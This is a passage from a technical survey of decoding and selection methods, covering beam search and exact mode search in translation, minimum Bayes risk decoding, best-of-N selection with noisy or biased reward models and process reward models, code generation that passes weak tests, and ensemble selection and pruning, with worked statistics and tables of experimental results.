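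In Shi and colleagues' example, the empty output scored −9.41 and the 20-token translation scored −10.2. Suppose the most probable first token has a probability of 0.5, which gives it a surprisal of 0.69. The end marker's surprisal of 9.41 is about 8.7 higher, and the square of that gap is 76. Even with $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the empty output's score to about −17, while the translation's score stays at −10.2 if it uses the most probable token at each step.

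On translation, exact search with this penalty nearly matched the BLEU score of beam search at its best width. The penalties also improved beam search at large widths. For English to French, ordinary beam search scored 36.42 at a width of 5 and 14.66 at a width of 500, where the best penalised version scored 36.35.

It is less clear whether evenness is the reason. Meister and colleagues also tried penalties that measure evenness more directly, such as the variance of the surprisal, and these worked worst. They suggest that the other penalties did better because they also discourage high surprisal in general. The results are therefore just as consistent with Cohen and Beck's simpler observation that very unlikely tokens tend to start bad outputs. The theory concerns what beam search avoids, so it is compatible with any of the explanations of how bad outputs get high scores.

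### A model tested on its own training data

If bad modes come from model errors, they should become rarer as those errors shrink. To test this, He and colleagues used 2,000 sentences from the training data. They trained the model without label smoothing or dropout, which both keep a network from fitting its data too closely, and it predicted more than 95% of the tokens correctly. They required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source, which ruled out empty ones. Even so, the exact searches in the whole study took almost 100 days on one graphics card.

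| Test | BLEU, width 5 | BLEU, exact search | Sentences better with exact search | Unchanged | Sentences worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, English to German | 30.49 | 27.33 | 250 | 1,638 | 431 |
| New sentences, German to English | 35.70 | 32.80 | 250 | 1,701 | 424 |
| Training sentences, English to German | 53.80 | 52.47 | 135 | 1,606 | 259 |
| Training sentences, German to English | 60.23 | 58.51 | 113 | 1,623 | 264 |

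The loss from exact search roughly halved but did not disappear. Label smoothing can't explain what remained, since it was off.

For most sentences, the human reference also had a lower model score than the beam search output, even in the training-data test. In one case the two differed by a single word, "in" instead of "of". The reference had a log-probability of −6.94 and the model's version −2.41, so the model assigned its own wording about 90 times the probability of the wording it had trained on.

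At 95% accuracy per token, the model would get all 30 tokens of a sentence right only about 21% of the time if mistakes were independent. The experiment shows that bad modes can persist in a very accurate model, but the claim that even a perfect model would have them still rests on Yoshida and colleagues' argument.

### Recent searches close to the mode

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have found the exact modes of a current large language model in open-ended text. Those modes would probably not be useful for long answers. A 1,000-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The lowest probability that Shi and colleagues reported for any first token was about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. If the end marker had that probability as the first token, the empty output would be almost a billion times as probable as the full answer.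 Current models may give an immediate end marker a lower probability, but nobody seems to have checked.

Several recent studies search for high-probability outputs without trying to find the mode, the single most probable output. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested eight ways of generating answers on six benchmarks, using models with up to about eight billion parameters. Some of the methods, such as narrow beam search and keeping the most probable of up to 32 samples, are designed to find outputs that are probable as a whole.

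Researchers found that, across different questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. This may only mean that models are more confident on easy questions. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on a set of mathematics problems, where it was positive. Adjusting a method's settings almost always changed the probability of its outputs, but accuracy moved in the opposite direction from probability about as often as in the same direction.

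High-probability outputs are useful when there is only one right answer. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) applies depth-first search to ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. The search abandons any partial answer whose probability drops below 9%, so it can return at most 11 complete answers. It matched the accuracy of beam search with a width of 4 and used about half the memory. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) removes unlikely tokens at each step and then lists different complete outputs one by one. For the same number of tokens, it covered more of the model's probability than random sampling did, and performed better. Both methods collect several candidates, so they don't rely on the single most probable output being right.

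### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz recommend a method that doesn't look for the mode. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the output that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model might have written. It needs a utility function $u(y, h)$, which measures how good an output $h$ would be if $y$ were the correct answer. Translation measures such as METEOR can serve as the utility. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

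1. Draw $S$ random outputs $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ from the model.
2. Treat each one in turn as a candidate $h$, and compute its average utility with all the samples as stand-ins for the correct answer.
3. Return the candidate with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u\bigl(y^{(s)}, h\bigr)$$

Suppose a model gives the empty output a probability of 10% and each of 30 good translations 3%. The mode is therefore the empty output. Let the utility be 1 for identical outputs, 0.6 for two different translations and 0 for a translation and an empty output. The empty output then has an expected utility of 0.10, while each translation has 0.03 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.6, or about 0.55. Although no single translation is very probable, each one scores higher than the empty output because it is similar to the other 29.

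Choosing the mode is a special case of the same rule, with a utility of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The empty output would then have the higher expected utility, 0.10 against 0.03. Requiring an exact match makes sense for a multiple-choice question but is strange for a translation, where a different wording may be just as good.

Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility. The last column of the table shows the METEOR score they would have gotten by using the reference to pick the best of the 30.

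| Languages | One random sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| English with Nepali or Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding did better than beam search where training data was scarce and the models were least certain, but worse for English and German. METEOR was both the utility and the final measure, which gives the method an advantage. He and colleagues note the same issue in later work. With COMET as the utility, the method beat beam search when COMET was also the final measure, but for large models beam search still scored higher on BLEU.

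Comparing $S$ samples with each other takes $S^2$ comparisons, or 900 for 30 samples. More samples make the estimate of each candidate's average utility more accurate, and a few bad samples have little effect on it. But the output can't be better than the best sample. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this limit by converting answers into a structured form in which the program can construct a new answer instead of choosing an existing one. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) applies the rule to models that mark the errors in a translation, where it replaces choosing the most probable output. In each case, the quality of the result depends on how well the utility function matches what people want from the output.

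## Choosing among many candidates with an unreliable scorer

A model's own probability is a poor guide to which of several answers is right, so many systems use a separate scorer. In best-of-N, this is usually a reward model that rates complete answers. For longer problems, a process reward model rates each reasoning step, so a beam search can drop a weak line of reasoning before it reaches an answer. These scorers also make mistakes, and the more candidates they score, the more likely it is that the highest score results from a mistake.

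### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten essays are equally good, and an examiner's marks have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each mark is right on average, but the highest mark goes to the essay with the largest error in its favor. That mark is about 7.7 points too high on average with ten essays, and about 12.5 points too high with 100.

A short calculation shows how fast this bias grows. Let $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ be normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $M$ be the largest of them. For any $t > 0$,

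$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{tM}\bigr] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\bigr] = n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of several positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

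The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. For the essays, this bound is 10.7 points with ten and 15.2 with 100, somewhat above the true averages. The bias keeps growing with $n$, but slowly.

### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use this bias to estimate how wide a beam should be. In their model, each selection step has one right candidate and $n-1$ wrong ones. The right candidate is better by a quality gap $D$, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

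The right candidate gets a single error, which is zero on average. The best-scoring wrong candidate has the largest of $n-1$ errors, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ on average. Dalal and colleagues expect search to help only while the gap is larger than this bonus:

$$D > \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n < 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is about 2.6 candidates when $D/\sigma$ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. Small improvements in the scorer therefore allow a much larger pool, and Dalal and colleagues advise improving the scorer before widening the beam. In their version of beam search, a beam of width $k$ extends each of its $k$ partial answers in $k$ ways, which produces $k^2$ candidates. The three limits therefore allow beam widths of at most 1, 2 and 9.

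### The same beam search with two scorers

They tested widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic, using three models with seven to eight billion parameters each. Each candidate was a whole step of reasoning, about a paragraph long. At a width of 1, the model wrote only one random continuation at each step, so there was no selection.

One scorer was perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability per token, so ranking by it is equivalent to ranking by length-normalised model score. The other was a process reward model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors.

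| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 | −5.4 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | −3.9 |
| Qwen | Process reward model | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 | +3.4 |
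| Llama | Process reward model | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | Process reward model | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 | +8.9 |

The drops in accuracy with perplexity as the scorer are uncertain. If we treat the results at beam widths 1 and 4 as independent, Llama's drop is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's about 1.2. The gains with the process reward model are between 1.9 and 2.1 standard errors. Both widths used the same questions, so a paired comparison might be more conclusive, but Dalal and colleagues don't report one.

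The experiment is stronger evidence that the scorer matters than that widening the beam does harm. At width 4, Llama did 11.1 points better with the process reward model than with perplexity, and Mistral did 12.7 points better. Each difference is about 2.7 standard errors.

It also doesn't test the formula directly, because Dalal and colleagues never measured $D$ or $\sigma$. They inferred a limit of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model from the same results that the formula is meant to explain. Wider beams required too much computation, since one run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on a single graphics card.

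Mistral's accuracy on biology questions, with perplexity as the scorer, fell from 63.0% at beam width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In 25 cases where width 1 was right and width 4 was wrong, the answer from width 4 consistently had the higher score. The search had succeeded in finding higher-scoring answers, so these were model errors rather than search errors.

In 44% of the selections in this subject, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart. Dalal and colleagues suggest using such small margins as a warning sign, since they can be measured without knowing the right answers. But the top two of many candidates often score close together even with a good scorer, and both may be right.

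Other experiments also found that the results of a search depend on its scorer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, compares process reward models trained in different ways, with the beam width fixed at 4 and between 4 and 12 continuations for each partial answer.

 

The best of these scorers beat one trained only on final answers by 4.9% on two sets of mathematics problems when the search had the most continuations to choose from. A scorer trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

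In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model rated partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. Larger search budgets improved the results in every setting. For one model on science questions, however, the search did worse than simply generating an answer, particularly at the smaller budgets. This is the opposite of what would happen if search became harmful only beyond a maximum useful width.

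### Is search beyond the limit worse than no search?

In Dalal and colleagues' model, a random pick from $n$ candidates is right with probability $1/n$. The right candidate's score has the same kind of error as the others' plus an advantage of $D$, so its chance of getting the top score is always above $1/n$. The table gives that chance for three values of $D/\sigma$.

| Candidates | Random pick | $D/\sigma = 1$ | $D/\sigma = 2$ | $D/\sigma = 3$ |
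|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 68% |

With $D/\sigma = 3$ and 100 candidates, just past the limit of 91, the right candidate still gets the top score 68% of the time, so passing the limit doesn't make search worse than a random pick. Accuracy decreases down each column only because the model assumes only one right candidate, however large the pool.

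In practice, a larger pool usually contains more right answers, and scoring error also raises the score of the best of them. Suppose 10% of answers are right. Among 1,000 answers, the bonus from error is about $2.5\sigma$ for the best of the 100 right ones and $3.2\sigma$ for the best of the 900 wrong ones. Among a million, the bonuses are about $4.4\sigma$ and $4.8\sigma$. The wrong answers' advantage from error shrinks, while the quality gap stays the same. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that the accuracy of best-of-N approaches 100% as N grows if both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance and right answers score higher on average.

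Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is cautious. A beam of width $k$ loses the right candidate only if at least $k$ wrong ones outrank it, and real pools may contain several right candidates. They call the limit a lower bound on the safe width, but this doesn't support their claim that search is expected to do harm beyond it, because wider beams may also be safe.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make a similar point about candidates of varying quality. If true quality $X$ and the scorer's error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a candidate with score $s$ has an expected quality of

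$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the essays' true quality varies as much as the examiner's errors do, we should expect an essay marked 12 points above average to be only 6 points above average in true quality. A higher mark still indicates a better essay, so noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection but never reverses it.

### Over-optimising a reward model

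Yet Gao and colleagues did see quality fall. Human judgements were too expensive for their experiment, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to choose the best of $n$ answers, and checked the chosen answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, following the formula

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

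Here $d$ measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that value. The decline is gradual because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$. If the score peaks at 100 answers, the gain doesn't disappear completely until about five million. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its score peaked at almost the same $d$.

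This is a controlled measurement of over-optimisation that uses the gold model's preferences in place of true quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors can't be independent normal noise, because such noise can't produce a peak. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the informal explanation that a larger $N$ makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors.

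Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of training data can support. In their theory, the possible gain is limited in two ways. Choosing among $n$ answers can't gain more than about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations of quality. And a scorer trained on $M$ comparisons has information about at most $2M$ answers, so it can't do better than finding the best of those. Up to constants, the achievable gain is

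$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $K$ is the square of Gao and colleagues' $d$.

Extra data therefore raises the ceiling on the gain slowly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 25%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. But the theorem only limits the gain and doesn't show that quality must fall with further selection.

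### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Yano and colleagues explain the fall as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With two answers, the scorer matters only if one is right and the other wrong. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and the scorer ranks such a pair correctly with probability $q$, going from one answer to two changes accuracy by

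$$p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

So a second answer helps whenever the scorer is better than a coin toss at comparing pairs. With many answers, the outcome depends on the extreme scores instead. If scores are normally distributed, the highest in each group is roughly its average plus its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2\log n}$. When wrong answers have the lower average but the larger standard deviation, their highest score eventually catches up, at about

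$$n^* = \exp\!\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D}{\sigma_w - \sigma_r}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $D$ is now the gap between the two average scores, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations for right and wrong answers.

Suppose right answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The scorer ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 71% of pairs, yet the wrong answers catch up at about seven samples. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is 1.25 instead, they catch up at about 3,000. In both cases, accuracy approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

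Very heavy-tailed scoring errors can have the same effect, but only if they favour wrong answers. If the errors for right answers have the heavier upper tail, more samples keep helping.

To see how often this happens, Yano and colleagues used several reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and an answering model. In 71% of the cases in one analysis, right answers had a higher average score, but wrong answers had a larger variance in their scores. Under the normal model, accuracy should eventually fall in all of these cases. The table shows what happened between 32 and 8,192 answers.

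| Reward model | All problems, 32 | All problems, 8,192 | Reward-hacking cases, 32 | Reward-hacking cases, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-based, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Reward hacking here means that accuracy improves at first and then falls as wrong answers receive the top scores. The last two columns cover only problems where this occurred, so a fall is expected. Accuracy over all problems still rose for each of these reward models, because the gains on the other problems were larger.

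Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early without knowing which answers are right. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher average represents the right answers, and stops sampling once the number of answers passes the estimated $n^*$. With the Llama-based reward model, the rule raised accuracy at 8,192 answers from 34.3% to 35.0% and reduced computation by 32%. With the Skywork models, it reduced computation by 21% to 28% and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

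### When the scorer has the wrong target

A scorer with no random error can also do harm if it is consistently biased toward the wrong answers. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study this in a model where each answer is a number and the scorer gives higher scores to numbers closer to its own target.

Suppose the answers are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the correct answer is 1, and the scorer rates answers higher the closer they are to 3. One random answer has an expected squared error of 2. Choosing the answer closest to 3 lowers this to 0.87 with two answers and 0.47 with five, because selection moves the choice from 0 towards the correct answer. With ten answers, the error rises to 0.63. As the pool grows further, the choice approaches 3 and the error approaches 4.

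In Halder and Pehlevan's analysis, more samples steadily reduce the error if the scorer's target is close enough to the truth. If the target is far off, the error can grow once the number of samples passes an optimum. They also find that picking an answer at random, with higher-scoring ones favoured, can work better than always taking the top-scoring one, which can amplify the scorer's bias.

Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same patterns on a set of school mathematics problems. When a general language model with a simple prompt judged the answers, the error was lowest at a limited number of samples. With a process reward model specialised in mathematics, the error fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew. They describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative, because the experiments don't measure the quantities in the theory.

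### When wrong programs pass the tests

When a model writes computer programs, the scorer is often a set of tests, and the system generates programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that extra attempts don't make the tests stricter. For example, one generated program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

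If a program is right with probability $p$, right programs always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability $f$, then the share of passing programs that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

This share is the ceiling on accuracy for a task, however many attempts the system makes, and it differs between tasks. Stroebl and colleagues give figures for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. On the easy 58% of tasks, its programs were right with probability 0.87, and on the hard 42% with probability 0.13. Wrong programs passed with probability 0.25. The table is calculated from these figures. In its last column, a right program counts as +1, a wrong one that passes as −1, and no program as 0.

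| Attempts allowed | Right program | Wrong program | No program passes | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.461 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.432 |

Accuracy never falls, but levels off at 71.6%. The value peaks at two attempts because the tasks left after early failures are mostly hard, and a passing program on a hard task is more likely to be wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong program is twice the reward for a right one, a single attempt is best.

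Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs, using a benchmark's original tests to accept programs and a much larger set to check them. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they examined. When the harm was high enough, it was best not to try at all. Weaker models' passing programs were also more often wrong, so some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

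These results depend on the tests being weak, and much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A proof checker that accepts only correct proofs imposes no such limit. For some models, the share of wrong programs grew slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher when mistakes did little harm.

### How accurate a scorer needs to be

An imperfect scorer can still make search far more efficient. Zhu and Lu (2026) prove this for sequential Monte Carlo in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*. Like beam search, sequential Monte Carlo keeps a fixed number of partial answers, but it chooses which ones to continue at random, favouring those whose estimated value has risen. The proof doesn't cover beam search, which always keeps the highest-scoring ones.

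The condition limits the scorer's Bellman error, which measures its inconsistency from one step to the next. An ideal scorer gives a partial answer the average score of its possible continuations, and the Bellman error measures how far the scorer departs from this. Zhu and Lu prove that if the error is at most of order $1/T$ for reasoning with $T$ steps, the computation needed grows only polynomially with $T$. Without a scorer for partial answers, it can grow exponentially.

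The $1/T$ condition makes sense because errors can multiply across steps. If each of 100 steps distorts the score by 1%, the total distortion is at most a factor of about 2.7. With 10% per step, it can reach almost 14,000.

However, the method searches for the answers with the highest final score. If those answers are wrong, an accurate scorer for the intermediate steps only helps the search find them sooner. The theorem therefore shows how to reduce search errors with little computation, but it doesn't reduce model errors in the final score.

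Dalal and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the highest score. This would give a more realistic estimate of the winner's quality, but subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score wouldn't change the ranking. To change which candidate wins, a correction has to lower some scores more than others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-N that works with a single reward model and doesn't retrain it. The alternative is to combine several reward models, which requires running all of them. Earlier work found that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

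## Experiments with ensembles whose members are selected or trained in sequence

Whether adding too many members can make an ensemble overfit depends on how it gets those members. Overfitting means fitting accidents of the data used for training or selection, so that results on new data get worse.

Averaging all the networks in an independently trained ensemble involves no further fitting to data. Choosing or weighting the networks by their results on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training, fits the ensemble to data a second time. In boosting, each new member is trained mainly on the examples that earlier members got wrong, so each addition can fit the ensemble more closely to the training data.

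A fall in accuracy on new data doesn't by itself prove overfitting, since the theorems on voting predict such falls even when nothing is fitted. The sign of overfitting is that results get better on the data used to build the ensemble but worse on new data.

### Averaging members trained independently

Random forests are convenient for testing the effect of ensemble size because decision trees take little computation to train. Probst and Boulesteix used 306 public data sets. They trained 1,000 forests per data set for the curves they examined closely, and averaged the results. On most data sets the error rate fell steadily as the forest grew, but on some it dropped steeply, then rose and levelled off.

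They measured the error "out of bag", so only the trees whose random resample left out a given training example vote on it. A resample of $n$ draws from $n$ examples misses any one of them with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, so in a forest of 500 trees about 184 vote on each example. None of those trees trained on it, so memorisation can't explain the rise in error. The cause is the one described earlier, a group of cases that a single tree gets wrong slightly more than half the time.

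Probst and Boulesteix conclude that the risk of overfitting known from boosting doesn't apply here, because each tree is trained independently of the others. The possible damage is also limited, since the error rate approaches a fixed value as the forest grows. They recommend using as many trees as computation allows and argue against tuning the number, although at least one software package offers a function for it. Their curves average 1,000 forests, and a curve from a single forest is much noisier. Picking the lowest point on that curve would be a form of selection and could fit noise.

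Probst and Boulesteix cite a study of 29 data sets in which using more than 128 trees hardly improved AUC, a measure of ranking.

The results for small neural networks are similar. Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, compared bagging with other kinds of ensemble on 23 data sets. Bagging trains each member on a random resample of the data, as a random forest does. It was almost always more accurate than a single network or tree, and most of the gain came from the first few members. A simpler ensemble, whose networks all used the full training set and differed only in their random starting weights, often did as well as bagging. The diminishing returns from extra members make them a poor use of computation, but they aren't a sign of overfitting.

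### What averaging does to confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Averaging probabilities tends to lower confidence. If member $i$ gives answer $a$ the probability $P_i(a)$, then

$$\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_a P_i(a)$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence in its top answer, and the right side is the members' average confidence in theirs. Suppose one member gives the first of two possible answers a probability of 0.9, and another member gives the second answer 0.7. Their average confidence is 0.8, but the ensemble gives the first answer only 0.6. The maximum is a convex function, so by the same argument as for convex losses, the expected confidence of an ensemble of exchangeable members never rises as members are added.

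An ensemble's lower confidence improves calibration if its members are overconfident. Suppose the members average 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the ensemble has 84% confidence and 83% accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from ten points to one. But if the members had averaged 80% confidence, they would already have been calibrated, and an ensemble with 74% confidence and 83% accuracy would be underconfident by nine points. Adding members can therefore improve accuracy while making calibration worse.

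Calibration can also get worse, because accuracy can fall faster than confidence. In the earlier example where cross-entropy improves while accuracy falls, a single member is 80% confident and 40% accurate. With very many members, confidence falls to 56% and accuracy to zero, so the gap between them widens from 40 points to 56.

Deep ensembles, which average the outputs of separately trained networks, have worked well in practice. *Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues, 2024) cites extensive comparisons in which they estimated uncertainty better than Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about a network's weights directly.

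### When removing a network lowers the error

An ensemble can improve when it loses a member, even if no overfitting has occurred. Zhou, Wu and Tang (2002), in *Ensembling Neural Networks*, worked out when this happens for networks that predict a number. Let $C_{ij}$ be the average product of the errors of networks $i$ and $j$, so that $C_{ii}$ is the mean squared error of network $i$. The plain average of $N$ networks has a mean squared error of

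$$E = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{ij}$$

Comparing this with the same formula for the other $N-1$ networks shows that removing network $k$ does no harm, and usually helps, if

$$E \le \frac{2\sum_{i \ne k} C_{ik} + C_{kk}}{2N-1}$$

The right side is large when network $k$ has large errors of its own or errors that resemble those of the other networks.

Suppose three networks each have a mean squared error of 1. The errors of the first two are unrelated, so $C_{12} = 0$, but the third shares part of its errors with both, so $C_{13} = C_{23} = 0.6$.

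| Network removed | Error of the remaining average | Right side of the condition | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – | – |
| First | 0.80 | 0.44 | No |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.44 | No |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.68 | Yes |

The third network is as accurate as the other two and isn't a copy of either, yet the ensemble is better without it. Adding the network would help if $C_{13}$ and $C_{23}$ were below 0.375. At 0.6, reducing its weight isn't enough, because its best nonnegative weight is zero.

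When networks choose between two answers by majority vote, removing one network can change the result only on examples where the vote is tied or decided by one vote. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar condition from those examples.

The condition is hard to apply because nobody knows the true values of $C_{ij}$. With 20 networks, there are 210 of these values to estimate and more than a million possible subsets. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every large pool. *Ensemble Pruning based on Objection Maximization with a General Distributed Framework* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that even approximating the best subset is intractable.

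Zhou and colleagues' method, GASEN, uses a genetic algorithm instead. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights for the networks, then repeatedly varies and recombines the sets that give the lowest validation error. GASEN then keeps the networks whose final weight exceeds 0.05, the average weight in a pool of 20, and gives them equal influence.

GASEN kept an average of 3.7 of the 20 networks on ten regression tasks and 7.1 on ten classification tasks. It predicted significantly better than both 20-network bagging and boosting on seven of the regression tasks and five of the classification tasks, and slightly worse than bagging on one classification task. Where it did better, it used about a third of the inference computation or less, although it still required training all 20 networks first.

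Disagreement between members does not reliably show which ones to keep. In *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, Bian and Chen (2019) write the error of a vote as the members' average error minus a diversity term. If two of three members are right, their average error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, so the diversity term is 1/3. If two are wrong, the average error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, so the term is −1/3. The members disagree equally in both cases. Bian and Chen find that greater diversity reduces error effectively only within certain ranges.

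### Greedy selection on a validation set

The usual alternative to a genetic algorithm is greedy selection. Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, introduced it in 2004 for libraries of thousands of models, and tested it on seven problems with ten measures of quality. It works as follows:

1. Train a pool of models and record their predictions on the validation set.
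2. Start with the model that does best on the validation set.
3. For each remaining model, average its predictions with those of the models already chosen, and measure the result on the validation set.
4. Add the model that gives the best result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to a maximum size, then return the ensemble from the step with the best validation result.

Choosing 15 models from a pool of 60 takes up to 795 comparisons, all on the same validation examples. With 200 examples and a true accuracy of 75%, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. If 60 models were equally good and made independent mistakes, the highest measured accuracy would be about 7 points above the true accuracy. With 976 such models, the gap would be about 10 points. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces this bias, but greedy selection increases it by favoring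 models that correct the ensemble's errors on the validation examples.

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, encountered this problem on 19 image classification tasks. Each task had only 1,000 labelled images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. They took networks already trained on large image collections, trained them further on each task, and used greedy selection to choose ensembles of up to 15 networks.

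At first they selected for validation accuracy. Each of the 200 validation images counted for half a percentage point, so a single image could determine which network they added, and several candidates often tied. Test accuracy did not rise steadily as the ensembles grew.

Selecting for the lowest cross-entropy gave higher test accuracy overall, and accuracy rose steadily with ensemble size. Ties are rare with this measure, because cross-entropy can improve even when no answer changes. However, selecting for accuracy gave better results for single networks and small ensembles.

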